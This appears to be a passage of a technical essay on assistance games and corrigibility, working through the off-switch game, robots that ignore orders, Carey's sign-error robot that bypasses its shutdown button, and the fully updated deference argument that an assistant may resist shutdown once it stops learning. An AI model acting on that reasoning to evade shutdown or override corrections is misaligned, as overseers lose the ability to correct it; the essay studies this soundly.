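How much harm a mistake does depends heavily on whether the person can undo it. If they lose only 1 point by pushing an unwanted mug back, the robot can act on a belief of just 1 in 11 that they want it. It would do more good than harm even if the true goal were missing from its candidates on most of the occasions when it acted. If the robot has already poured coffee into the mug, pushing it back doesn't undo the mistake.

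Speed matters because people need time to notice a mistake. Suppose someone takes two seconds to see that something is wrong and press stop. A robot arm that fetches one wrong object in that time does 20 points of damage. A program that takes 50 wrong actions a second, each equally harmful, does 2,000 points of damage before it stops. Software agents can therefore carry out most of a wrong goal before anyone checks on them.

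A wrong belief does more harm when the robot has more power. A robot with a high α can override the person's attempts to correct it. A robot that controls more of the kitchen can damage more of the things its objective leaves out, and damage them more severely. A weaker robot does less harm, but it is also less useful when its belief is right.

A wrong guess can even leave the person better off if the guessed goal overlaps with the true one. Ghose and colleagues give the example of a robot that helps a mason lay bricks. Rain sends the crew indoors to put up drywall, and noise prevents the mason from telling the robot. The water and buckets the robot has brought are still useful for rinsing tools and cleaning surfaces, but any mortar it mixes after the rain starts gets in the way.

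## Does uncertainty about the goal make the assistant defer?

So far, the robot at the kitchen table has either acted or waited. It could also announce its next action and give the person a chance to stop it. Someone who wants the kettle would turn down the mug, and the robot's false belief would do no harm. But a robot that is 99.6% sure the person wants the mug may estimate that asking has little benefit.

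*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a robot gains by asking a person before it acts, even if nobody has programmed it to obey. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person. Only the person knows U, but the robot aims for the outcome worth most to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

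A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Asking therefore earns U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones. The robot's gain from asking, compared with the better of its other two options, is:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E is the average over the robot's beliefs about U. Δ is never negative, because deciding after you learn whether an action is good is at least as good as deciding before. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or do harm. Such a robot has no reason to disable its off switch, since a rational person only stops actions that would have made things worse.

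The table uses the earlier payoffs, in which fetching the right object gains 10 points and fetching the wrong one loses 20.

| Belief in the mug | Fetch it at once | Do nothing | Ask first | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 66.7% | 0 | 0 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 80% | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 99.6% | 9.87 | 0 | 9.96 | 0.09 |

The last row shows the robot's belief after the kettle-seeker's ten moves. The robot values the veto at 0.09 points, which is the 20-point loss from a mistake multiplied by the small probability it assigns to making one. The veto is actually worth 20 points for this person.

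### The price of asking

The game assumes that asking carries no penalty. If the person loses just 0.1 points from the delay, the robot that is wrongly 99.6% sure they want the mug fetches it without asking. Lowering the penalty only postpones the point at which the robot stops asking, from five forward moves with a penalty of 1 point to eight with a penalty of 0.1.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines this assumption, along with the assumptions that the game is played only once and that the person is rational. An assistant is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Minor changes to the assumptions can make the assistant incorrigible, although the post suggests that a looser kind of corrigibility might still prevent the worst outcomes. The arithmetic gives some support to this suggestion. If fetching the wrong object would lose 2,000 points instead of 20, asking would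 be worth about 8.9 points at the same belief, and a small delay wouldn't matter. However, this requires the robot to know that the penalty is that large.

The presence of other assistants can also discourage an assistant from waiting. If two robots share a kitchen and each expects the other to act without asking, both have a reason to hurry. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether such agents remain corrigible when several of them interact.

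The incentive to defer disappears when the same action is best under every listed goal, as with moving the kettle aside. The robot then assigns zero probability to harm, so Δ is zero even before the person moves. If delay carries any penalty, the robot moves the kettle without asking.

### When the person might press the wrong button

A robot also has less reason to ask if it thinks the person makes mistakes. Suppose it expects them to answer wrongly a fraction e of the time. If the robot is 80% sure of U, asking is worthwhile as long as e is below one third. If it is 99.6% sure, e must be below about 0.9%, even if asking carries no penalty. A robot that is completely certain of U expects to do worse by asking if it thinks there is any chance of a wrong answer.

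An assistant is sometimes right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch within the toddler's reach. But a robot whose candidate goals don't include the person's true goal can treat a competent adult in much the same way.

For a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they derived:

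Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

π is the probability that the person allows the action, and π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U. C is the event that the person overrides what the robot would have done alone. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the button were pressed at random, as lightning might press it. The first term is the value of the information in the person's choice. For a perfectly rational person, with μ and σ both equal to 1, Δ is about 0.083. If σ falls to 0.5, Δ falls to about 0.004, so halving the robot's uncertainty cuts the incentive about twentyfold.

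A designer could make the robot less certain than its evidence warrants. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, this gave the robot more incentive to ask but made it less valuable to the person, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise finds that a robot with too much uncertainty is too inefficient to be useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the person isn't fully rational, the robot needs some uncertainty to leave its switch alone, but the robot at 99.6% shows that uncertainty isn't always enough.

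### Should a robot follow orders?

In the off-switch game, the person's veto is final once the robot has asked. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied a robot that receives an order at every step and may ignore it. The person's reward is a weighted sum of features, and the robot infers the weights, θ, from the orders.

If the person is rational, the best robot always obeys. If the person sometimes gives bad orders, the best robot takes the action that is best under its posterior mean for θ. On average it does better than a robot that always obeys, and it can do so only by disobeying. The more mistakes the person makes, the larger this advantage eventually becomes, though the robot also learns more slowly.

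All this holds if the robot's model is correct. Milli and colleagues also proved that a robot that acts on its estimate of θ follows an order only if some θ in its candidate set makes that order the best action. At the kitchen table, the robot's candidate goals are that the person wants the mug or wants the plate. If the person says "bring me the kettle", the kettle is the wrong object under both goals, so the robot does better by waiting, whatever probabilities it assigns to the two goals and however often the person asks.

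"Stop" works badly too. Suppose the robot is reaching for the mug and assumes people give the wrong order one time in a hundred. One "stop" divides the odds for the mug by 99, from 224 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1. The robot needs only 2 to 1 to continue, so it carries on. A second "stop" makes the odds about 44 to 1 for the plate, and the robot fetches the plate.

### Missing and extra features

Milli and colleagues simulated a robot with the wrong set of features. The person followed the Boltzmann model in choosing among ten possible orders, usually described by ten features. The paper's β is the inverse of the one used so far, so zero means perfectly rational and a large value means random. Its usual setting of 2 corresponds to 0.5 on the earlier scale. *The Off-Switch Game* also uses the inverted scale.

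The simulated robot used the θ that made the orders most probable, without any prior. One advantage of this estimate is that a robot using it follows its first order if any robot of this kind would. Another is that the robot takes the same actions even if it is wrong about β.

Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than a robot with the correct features. They still did better than a robot that followed every order, and eventually gained the maximum possible advantage over it. Robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, because an order that makes sense only because of a missing feature looked to them like a mistake. They could do worse than the robot that followed every order.

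This is good evidence that leaving features out is more dangerous than adding irrelevant ones. But the robots with extra features had all the real ones too, so the simulations didn't test a long list that still omits what the person cares about. The simulated person also made exactly the kind of mistakes the robot expected.

Milli and colleagues proposed a way for the robot to detect missing features. The robot obeys every order for an initial period (ten orders in their test). For each order, it finds the θ that best explains that order alone and checks whether the order is the best action under that θ. This check should nearly always succeed if the robot has enough features, so if it often fails, the robot obeys from then on. When features were missing, this robot did better than one that didn't check. It did equally well when it had the right features.

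The order to bring the kettle would fail the check, so the robot would learn to obey it. However, the check can't detect a missing goal if its orders also suit a listed goal. For example, a person might ask for the mug because it is too near the edge of the table. That order would pass the check, and the robot may then fill the mug with coffee.

Carey (2017) gives a more worrying counterexample in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. Suppose the robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and the robot always carries out the bad one. The person keeps ordering the good one. The robot predicts every order correctly, passes the check, and does the bad action from then on. If the good action is shutting down, the robot ignores shutdown orders permanently. The method can therefore catch some errors in the robot's model of the person's preferences, but it relies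 on the rest of the software being right.

### A robot with a sign error

Carey also built a game in which the robot's reward function may contain a programming mistake. The person's θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot calculate the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. The robot doesn't account for the possibility of this error.

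A faulty robot estimates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both values are greater than 1, so nothing the person says about θ can change its choice. The table shows the best result any person can achieve.

| Robot | θ | Probability | Action | Value | Contribution to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 45% | Risky | 2 | 0.90 |
| Correct | 1 | 45% | Safe | 1 | 0.45 |
| Sign error | 0 | 5% | Risky | 2 | 0.10 |
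| Sign error | 1 | 5% | Risky | −50 | −2.50 |

The average is −1.05, so the person would be better off without the robot. Giving the robot an option to shut down partway through the risky action doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates no benefit from using it.

Hard-coding the robot to shut down when told to, whatever it believes, does help. The person can order the safe action and then order a shutdown if the robot starts on the risky one anyway. A correct robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, so the average is 0.9.

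This works only if the robot can't avoid the button. If the faulty robot can bypass the button and still reach the risky outcome, it does so, and the average is negative again. Carey considers rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown. A large reward makes correct robots shut down too, so nobody benefits. A reward equal to what the robot would have received by continuing works if avoiding the button leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it leaves the robot even slightly better off, for example because it might have another use for the button's parts.

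Carey chose these numbers to show that deference can fail, so the game gives no estimate of how often it does. With the same payoffs and no shutdown at all, the average would be positive if fewer than 1 in 17 robots had sign errors. Carey argues that a wrong prior could cause the same failure. A candidate set without the true goal is a wrong prior. He wants the robot to have a small shutdown module that people can verify separately from the rest of the robot, and no incentive to remove it. His paper leaves open how to build such a robot.

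### Fully updated deference

A correctly programmed robot can also lose its reason to defer as it learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that, in their game, the person's decision is the only source of information about U. If the robot had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed this into a general objection called the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection and records an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who helped to develop the off-switch game. The argument has five premises:

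1. An uncertain assistant defers because the person's decision gives it information about the goal.
2. That decision is informative only if the person's behaviour depends on the goal. The assistant can therefore also learn the goal by watching the person and asking questions.
3. When more evidence is no longer worth the cost of getting it, the assistant acts on the average of the remaining candidates. It may still be uncertain, but uncertainty that it can't reduce gives it no reason to defer.
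4. The goal it acts on at that point differs from what the person wants.
5. A capable assistant can foresee that it will finish learning. It expects to do more good by staying on until then than by letting someone switch it off now.

If all five hold, the assistant resists being switched off, and it may start resisting while it is still uncertain. The post gives the example of an assistant that will cover the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People tell it to shut down because it doesn't know the colour. It asks them what the colour is, and once it knows, it needs nothing more from them.

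The same reasoning applies to the kitchen table example. Suppose the person wants the kettle, but the robot still assigns a probability of one half each to the mug and the plate.

| Robot's option | Value the robot expects | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the mug now | −5 | −20 |
| Accept shutdown | 0 | 0 |
| Keep watching, then fetch the likelier object | Nearly 10 | −20 |

The robot is too uncertain to act yet, but it still prefers staying on to being switched off because it expects that watching longer will show whether the person wants the mug or the plate. That would be true if the person wanted one of them.

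Premises 1 to 3 follow from how a Bayesian assistant makes decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a planner that can't learn more about its reward behaves exactly as if it knew the average reward for certain. Premise 5 needs an assistant that plans ahead and has some way to resist, which a simple robot arm may lack. Most of the disagreement is over premise 4.

### Can the replies rescue deference?

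Russell replies that an assistant could become certain of a very bad goal only if its prior gave every other goal zero probability. If the true goal has some probability at the start, the evidence should eventually favour it. An assistant that then refuses to be switched off wouldn't be corrigible, but it would be right to think it can do more good by continuing, and the person would have no reason to correct it.

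This reply is sound if the true goal is on the list and the behavioural model is accurate. It also shows that fully updated deference isn't a separate problem from misspecification, because both arise when the assistant learns the wrong thing. But it doesn't give a designer a way to get the true goal onto the list. Making the assistant more capable doesn't necessarily fix the error either, because it can get better at predicting where the person's hand will go and still judge every outcome by a list that omits the kettle.

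Yudkowsky answers that every rule anyone can currently state for learning people's goals would settle on something far from what they want. He adds that a perfect rule would produce an assistant that needs no correction, which isn't the same as one that accepts correction. The second point is right, but he doesn't prove the first in the exchange, and it is probably too strong for an assistant with a narrow job, such as opening folders. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* concludes that the two men disagree about whether an assistant could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. This can certainly happen when the true goal is missing from a fixed set of candidates.

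Russell also argues that a nearly correct goal would be good enough, because people who get at least 99.9% of the value they could have had are probably still much better off than they would be without help. That is true, but it assumes that the substitute goal is close to the true one in value. The inference selects goals that closely predict the person's actions, and these may differ greatly from the true goal in value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem shows how much value can be lost when a goal omits even one thing people care about.

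His third reply is that continuing to watch is also an action, so the assistant can ask permission for it. If watching is certain to be harmless, there is no problem. If it might do harm, for instance by blocking a railway line, the assistant has a reason to ask. This protects people only from harms the assistant can represent. The robot at the table can't represent any way that watching could hurt someone who wants the mug or the plate, so it would treat an order to shut down as the person's mistake.

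A more modest defence is that, although deference ends once the assistant has learned all it can, this may take a long time, which designers could use to improve the model. This plan is reasonable when the assistant has many candidates that are hard to tell apart, as when the robot couldn't distinguish five objects beside the kettle. With only two candidates, the robot was nearly certain after ten moves. The plan also requires the assistant to let designers change its model, which is part of what premise 5 puts in doubt.

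The most promising reply is that a surprising shutdown order is evidence that the assistant is missing a hypothesis. If a good reasoner saw people do something it had given a one-in-a-billion chance, it would doubt that its list of explanations was complete and look for new ones.

Suppose the robot offers the mug five times and the plate five times, and the person refuses every offer. If people answer wrongly 1% of the time, then whether the person wants the mug or the plate, five of the ten refusals must be mistakes, which has a probability of about 1 in 10 billion. A reasonable observer would conclude that the person wants something else, and a good assistant should too. But the mug and plate refusals cancel out, so a robot that started with odds of 224 to 1 for the mug still has those odds. Bayes' rule can't lead it to reject every goal on a fixed list. It needs an addition, such as a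 catch-all hypothesis for "none of the listed goals".

### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and finds that the robot's best policy may be to act without asking, even when the person is rational and the payoffs are correct.

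In one example, a person wants to delete some files. Their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has code that is legacy or modern, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
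| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from the question. Their best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and approve on version 2.0, where it is 2, for an overall average of 1. The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code. The person can then infer from a question that the code is modern. They still refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, and the overall average rises to 7/4.

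An assistant can always defer if its observations would add nothing to what the person already knows, and it never needs to defer if the person's observations would add nothing to what it knows. Garber and colleagues show that the cases in between are irregular. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always asks if the person can see only the first digit. If the person can see the full number, the best assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Because the assistant never asks about that type, the person can work out which type a question is about, and someone on version 1.1 can safely approve it.

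Letting the assistant send more messages before it acts can also make it ask less. In some games, adding one possible message changes the best policy from always asking to almost never asking. Designers therefore can't assume that better-informed people or more communication will make an assistant more deferential.

In these examples the person benefits when the assistant acts alone, because both have the right payoffs. A missing goal is more dangerous because it makes the assistant misjudge who knows more. The person at the table knows their own goal, and the robot has only seen moves that result from it, so the robot knows nothing about the goal that the person doesn't. But the robot's model implies that it has already learned from ten moves nearly everything the person could tell it.

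### Ranking deference above the task

A designer can instead reward deference directly, so that it doesn't depend on what the assistant believes about the goal. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes five separate objectives, in order of priority:

1. Wait for the person's approval.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions that permanently remove future options.
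5. Do the task.

The assistant multiplies its score on each of these objectives by a weight and adds the results. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for acting without approval. For example, suppose the task is worth between −20 and 20 points. If any irreversible step incurs the full penalty on the fourth objective, weights of 83, 50, 42, 41 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Waiting scores +1 on the first objective and acting alone scores −1, a difference of 166 points after weighting, while the task can make a difference of at most 40. The robot therefore asks at a belief of 99.6% just as it would at 50%, even with a penalty of 0.1 for delay.

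Nayebi proves that the best policy in a single round always waits for approval, whatever the person and the assistant each know. This policy therefore avoids Garber and colleagues' irregular cases, but gives up the extra value the assistant could have gained by acting alone. If the assistant's learned objectives contain errors, the chance of failure in one round is at most proportional to the size of those errors.

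The guarantee for longer interactions is much weaker. It requires each safety margin to exceed an upper bound on the value of later rounds. By the theorem's definitions, the smallest margin is less than a quarter of the largest possible score for one round, so the condition can hold only if the discount factor γ is below 1/9. The assistant must therefore value a point in the next round at less than a ninth of a point now. With γ at 0.1, the theorem also multiplies the errors by about 1.1 billion over ten rounds, so its bound on the chance of failure is informative only if the errors are extremely small.

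The single-round result is still an improvement when the true goal is missing, because the robot can ask without having the kettle on its list. The person then has to catch the mistakes. Nayebi shows that a corrigible assistant can still do harm on average, and his guarantee of benefit requires the person to stop every action they should expect to be worse than shutting down. Someone who says yes without looking up from their newspaper doesn't meet that condition. The assistant must also represent "waiting" and "the off switch" correctly, so Carey's robot that confuses two actions could still fail. Nayebi would hard-wire the objectives but expects machine learning to supply the signals that score them, whereas Carey wanted a module small enough to verify.

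*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes another approach that needs no uncertainty about the goal. Thornley proposes an agent with incomplete preferences, which is neutral between running for a longer or a shorter time. Such an agent wouldn't resist shutdown to gain more time, even if it were certain the person wanted the mug. But it might not ask before fetching the mug, so a person who wanted something else would still have to notice the mistake in time to press the switch.

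## Can the assistant notice that no candidate fits?

Random movement explains the kettle-seeker's ten moves more than 94 times better than the goal of reaching the mug does. The simplest way to let the robot use this evidence is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the listed goals", to its candidates.

### Adding "none of these" to the list

Suppose the designer gives the catch-all a prior of 0.05 and splits the rest evenly between the mug and the plate. The catch-all doesn't name a goal, so a planner can't compute which moves would serve it. The designer instead assumes that, under the catch-all, the person moves at random, with a probability of one third for each direction.

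| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the ten moves | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 0.475 | 1 in 5.6 million | 0.09 |
| Plate | 0.475 | 1 in 1.25 billion | Below 0.001 |
| None of these | 0.05 | 1 in 59,049 | 0.91 |

Without the catch-all, the robot assigned the mug a probability of 99.6%. Adding the catch-all also does little harm when the person really wants the mug, since its posterior is only 0.005 after that person's ten moves.

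But the robot fetches the mug as soon as the probability it assigns to the mug passes two thirds, without waiting for ten moves. If the eight forward moves come first, that probability peaks at 0.648 after two moves and then falls, so the robot never acts. If the single move to the left comes first, the probability rises to 0.84 and the robot fetches the mug at once.

### How likely is "none of these"?

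The robot stayed below its threshold by a small margin, which a slightly lower prior would have removed. The table assumes the forward moves come first.

| Prior for the catch-all | Highest belief in the mug | Does the robot fetch it? | Catch-all after ten moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.95 | Yes, after two moves | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.82 | Yes, after two moves | 0.66 |
| 0.04 | 0.68 | Yes, after two moves | 0.89 |
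| 0.05 | 0.65 | No | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | No | 0.98 |

Each of the kettle-seeker's moves multiplies the odds of the catch-all against the mug by about 1.58 on average. The catch-all overtakes the mug after about 5 moves if its prior is 0.05, 14 if it is 0.001, and 29 if it is one in a million. A low prior only delays detection, but the delay matters when the robot acts after two moves.

A high prior makes the robot slower to help people whose goal is on the list. Here the delay is small. With a prior of 0.2, the robot still fetches the mug after one move to the left, and with 0.5 it needs two. The right prior depends on how often people want something that isn't on the list, which a designer has to estimate from experience.

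### What does "none of these" predict?

The choice of likelihood can matter even more. Random movement worked well as a catch-all because the hand had only three possible moves. Suppose the hand can also move back, up or down, or stay still, and that people who want the mug or the plate almost never do any of these. Random movement now gives each move a probability of one seventh, or about 0.14, less than the 0.20 that the mug model gives a forward move. The same ten moves are now about 50 times more likely under the mug model than under the catch-all, and the robot becomes more than 99% sure that the person wants the mug.

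A real arm can move in far more than seven ways, so almost any purposeful reach looks more like a reach for one of the candidates than like random twitching.

A designer could use a more adaptable catch-all, which assumes that the person favours some directions but treats every mix of directions as equally likely beforehand. With three possible moves, this version makes the kettle-seeker's moves about ten times as probable as random movement does, and its posterior reaches 0.99. With seven possible moves, its posterior reaches only about 0.45. No catch-all can give every possible sequence a high probability, because the probabilities must add up to one.

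The robot also needs a value for each of its actions if the catch-all is true. These examples assume that fetching the mug would then lose 20 points, as it does when the person wants the kettle. The designer would have to guess this value for an action such as clearing away a newspaper.

### Estimating β instead of fixing it

Someone whose goal is missing from the list looks careless under every listed goal. The Boltzmann model already has a setting for carelessness, β, which the robot has so far kept at 1. The robot could instead estimate the β that best explains the person's moves under each goal.

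| Moves | Best β if the goal is the mug | Best β if the goal is the plate |
|---|---|---|
| The mug-seeker's ten | 1 | 0 |
| The kettle-seeker's ten | 0 | 0 |

The kettle-seeker's moves are worse than random moves for getting the mug or the plate, so the best-fitting β is zero for both. If β is low even for the best candidate, the list may be missing the person's goal. Researchers call this use of β situational confidence. The robot doesn't rescale the β estimates to add up to one, as it does with the posterior, so each estimate measures how well a candidate fits on its own rather than relative to the others.

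Estimating β also handles seven possible moves better. If the mug model gives each of the four extra moves a probability of one in a thousand, the β that best fits the kettle-seeker's moves under that model is about 0.5, well below the mug-seeker's value of about 1. Because it is no longer zero, the designer has to choose a threshold between the two values.

The robot has to treat a low β as a warning in its own right, or it may still fetch the mug. A β of 0 means random movement, so a robot that starts out 5% sure that β is 0 and 95% sure that β is 1 does almost the same calculation as one with the original catch-all. After the ten moves, it is 91% sure that β is 0. However, it still assumes that the person wants the mug or the plate, and it splits that 91% evenly between them. If the forward moves come first, it is 74% sure overall that the person wants the mug after two moves, and it fetches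 the mug.

### A drone that doubts its predictions

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, reinterpreted β as "model confidence". Their robot was a small quadcopter that had to cross a room without hitting a person walking there. It predicted the person's path from a set of possible destinations.

After each step the person took, the quadcopter updated its probabilities for about ten values of β. When low values became likely, its predictions spread out over more of the room and it took a wider path. Between steps, it moved the probabilities slightly back towards an even spread, so that older evidence counted for less and its predictions could narrow again if the person started behaving predictably.

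The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. They compared the adaptive version with versions that fixed β at 0.05 or 10. When people walked around a coffee spill that the quadcopter had no information about, the adaptive version generally kept farther away from them and reached its destination sooner. In another test, people walked to two places on the quadcopter's list and then to one that wasn't. All three versions kept a similar minimum distance from the person, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

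When the true goal was missing from the candidates, the measured benefit was speed rather than safety. The walkers were recorded, so they couldn't react to the quadcopter. The quadcopter also had an easier job than an assistant, because it had its own destination and only had to predict where the person might be, not what they wanted.

### Pushes that don't make sense

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, applied the idea to a robot arm that learns what a person wants. The arm carries a cup, and the person pushes on the arm to correct it. The robot gives a weight to each feature it can measure, such as the cup's height above the table, and each set of weights is a candidate goal. If the person cares about a feature that the robot can't measure, their goal is not among the candidates.

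A push meant for one feature usually changes others too. Someone who pushes the arm away from their body may also lower it a little, and an ordinary robot then learns that they want the cup closer to the table. Bobu and colleagues' robot compares the push with the smallest push that would have changed the features it knows about by the same amount:

β̂ = k / (2 · λ · (‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here β̂ is the estimate of β, u is the person's push, u\* is the smallest push with the same effect on the known features, k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ sets how much effort matters. Suppose a downward push of strength 2 would have lowered the cup just as much. If the person pushed mostly sideways with strength 10, the difference between the squared strengths of u and u\* is 96. If they pushed almost straight down with strength 2.5, the difference is 2.25, and the estimated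 confidence β̂ is about 43 times higher.

To test the estimate, the researchers asked 12 people to push the arm once to change its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. They then calculated β̂ with different features included or left out. Confidence was significantly higher when the robot's model included the feature the person was trying to change (p = 0.0017), and close to zero when it didn't. Pushes meant to change a missing feature also noticeably changed the included ones, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things the person didn't mean to teach it.

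The robot uses its confidence to decide how much to learn:

new weight = old weight − step size · w · change in the feature

The number w is between 0 and 1 and depends on how likely it is that a known feature explains the push. Ordinary learning always sets w to 1.

To calculate w, the robot compares the known features with what is in effect a catch-all, which predicts that the push will change those features by a random amount around the current plan. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu et al., 2020) shows that the result depends heavily on the spread of those random changes. If the spread is far too wide or far too narrow, the catch-all gives the observed change almost no probability, so the robot learns from every push. The researchers set the spread using pushes whose purpose they knew, and they hadn't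 found a way to automate this.

### Does the robot learn fewer wrong things?

Both papers report the same user study, in which 12 people corrected a real robot arm as it carried a cup to a table. The arm held the cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two. For each fault, the robot's model included the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. Participants saw the correct movement beforehand, so everyone was trying to teach the same thing. Each participant used both a robot that estimated β and one that learned fully from every push, without knowing how either worked.

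Regret here was the difference between the features of the movement the participants wanted and those of the one the robot made.

| Measure | Feature missing | Feature present |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
| Total change in the weights during learning | Smaller with estimated β (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

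In a questionnaire, participants reported less unintended learning with the estimated β (p = 0.0046). Their ratings of how well the robot completed the task and understood what they wanted did not differ significantly. This is expected, because ignoring a push meant to correct the cup's angle keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it to hold the cup upright.

This is good evidence that the method reduces unintended learning in simple tasks. With only 12 participants, the lack of a significant difference when the feature was present doesn't prove that the two robots performed equally well. The researchers also calibrated the robot on pushes about the same features they later tested.

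### Whole demonstrations

The 2020 paper extended the method to complete demonstrations. Twelve people guided the arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to just above a table, passing a laptop on the way. The robot's model used three features: how efficiently the arm moved, how close the cup was to the table and how far it was from the laptop. The model included 19 combinations of weights for these features and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. A robot using this method can report a missing goal if the most probable β is below a set threshold for every combination.

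| What people tried to do | Did the robot know the feature? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | Low confidence in all the weights |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | Some demonstrations gave high confidence that people were avoiding the laptop |
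| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | One demonstration was unclear, but all 12 together gave the right weights |

In the laptop test, two people came too close to the laptop. When the robot combined all 12 demonstrations, it still found the right weights, but the most probable β was about 1, compared with 100 for a single good demonstration. So β reflects how well people demonstrate as well as whether their goal is among the candidates.

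The last row shows a mistake in the behavioural model. By the robot's definition, the best way to stay close to the table was to lower the cup immediately and then slide it along just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually, which felt more natural, so the robot interpreted their movements as careless. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people act.

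### Giving control back to the user

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, used situational confidence in shared autonomy. The robot estimates β separately for each goal from the movement so far. The estimate depends on S, the movement's suboptimality, which is the extra cost the person has taken on if that goal is the true one:

S = cost so far + cost of the best way to finish − cost of the best path from the start

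Under the Boltzmann model, and with a standard approximation that treats the cost as bowl-shaped around the best path, the logarithm of the movement's probability is:

−β · S + (t · k / 2) · log β + terms that don't depend on β

Here t is the number of time steps and k is the number of dimensions in each action. The first term makes a large β less probable when the person wastes effort. The second makes a large β more probable, because a careful person's movements cluster around the best path, which makes any path near it more likely. The total is highest where its slope is zero:

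−S + t · k / (2β) = 0, which gives β̂ = t · k / (2S)

Confidence is therefore proportional to the number of time steps divided by the suboptimality, S. The number of time steps is included because even a careful person makes more small errors on a longer task, which would otherwise lower the estimate. If the person moves perfectly, S is zero and the estimate would be infinite, so Zurek and colleagues add a constant to S.

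Suppose the mug is 30 cm to the left of the hand's starting point and 40 cm ahead, so the direct route is 50 cm. The kettle is 40 cm straight ahead. The cost of a path is its length in centimetres. The hand moves in two dimensions and the added constant is 1, so the formula becomes t / (S + 1). The hand has moved eight steps of 5 cm each.

| What the person does | S for the mug | Confidence in the mug | Person's share of control |
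|---|---|---|---|
| Moves straight towards the mug | 0 | 8 | One eighth |
| Moves towards the mug with some wobble | 3 | 2 | Half |
| Moves straight to the kettle | 20 | 0.38 | All |

In the last row, the hand has travelled 40 cm and would need another 30 to reach the mug, for a total of 70 cm instead of 50. If the plate is the same distance to the right, the confidence for the plate is also 0.38. The last column follows Zurek and colleagues' rule for policy blending, which gives the person a 1/β̂ share of control when confidence is above 1 and full control otherwise.

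### Belief and confidence side by side

Zurek and colleagues compared belief with confidence using a simulated arm that followed the best path to a goal missing from the robot's list. The robot's belief in one of the two listed goals quickly went to 1, so sharing control according to belief would have left the user with no control. Confidence in both listed goals stayed low enough to leave the user in full control. In a workshop version of the paper, they explain that a robot using belief avoids this error only if the user happens to move in a way that is equally unlikely under all the listed goals.

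They then asked 11 people to steer the simulated arm with a keyboard to reach a listed goal, reach an unlisted goal, and pour out a cup at an unlisted place. Each person tried the tasks with no assistance, with the confidence-based method, and with ordinary assistance, which helped more as the arm got closer to the predicted goal. The researchers based ordinary assistance on distance instead of belief because distance was less likely to fail when the goal was unlisted. This made the comparison fairer to ordinary assistance.

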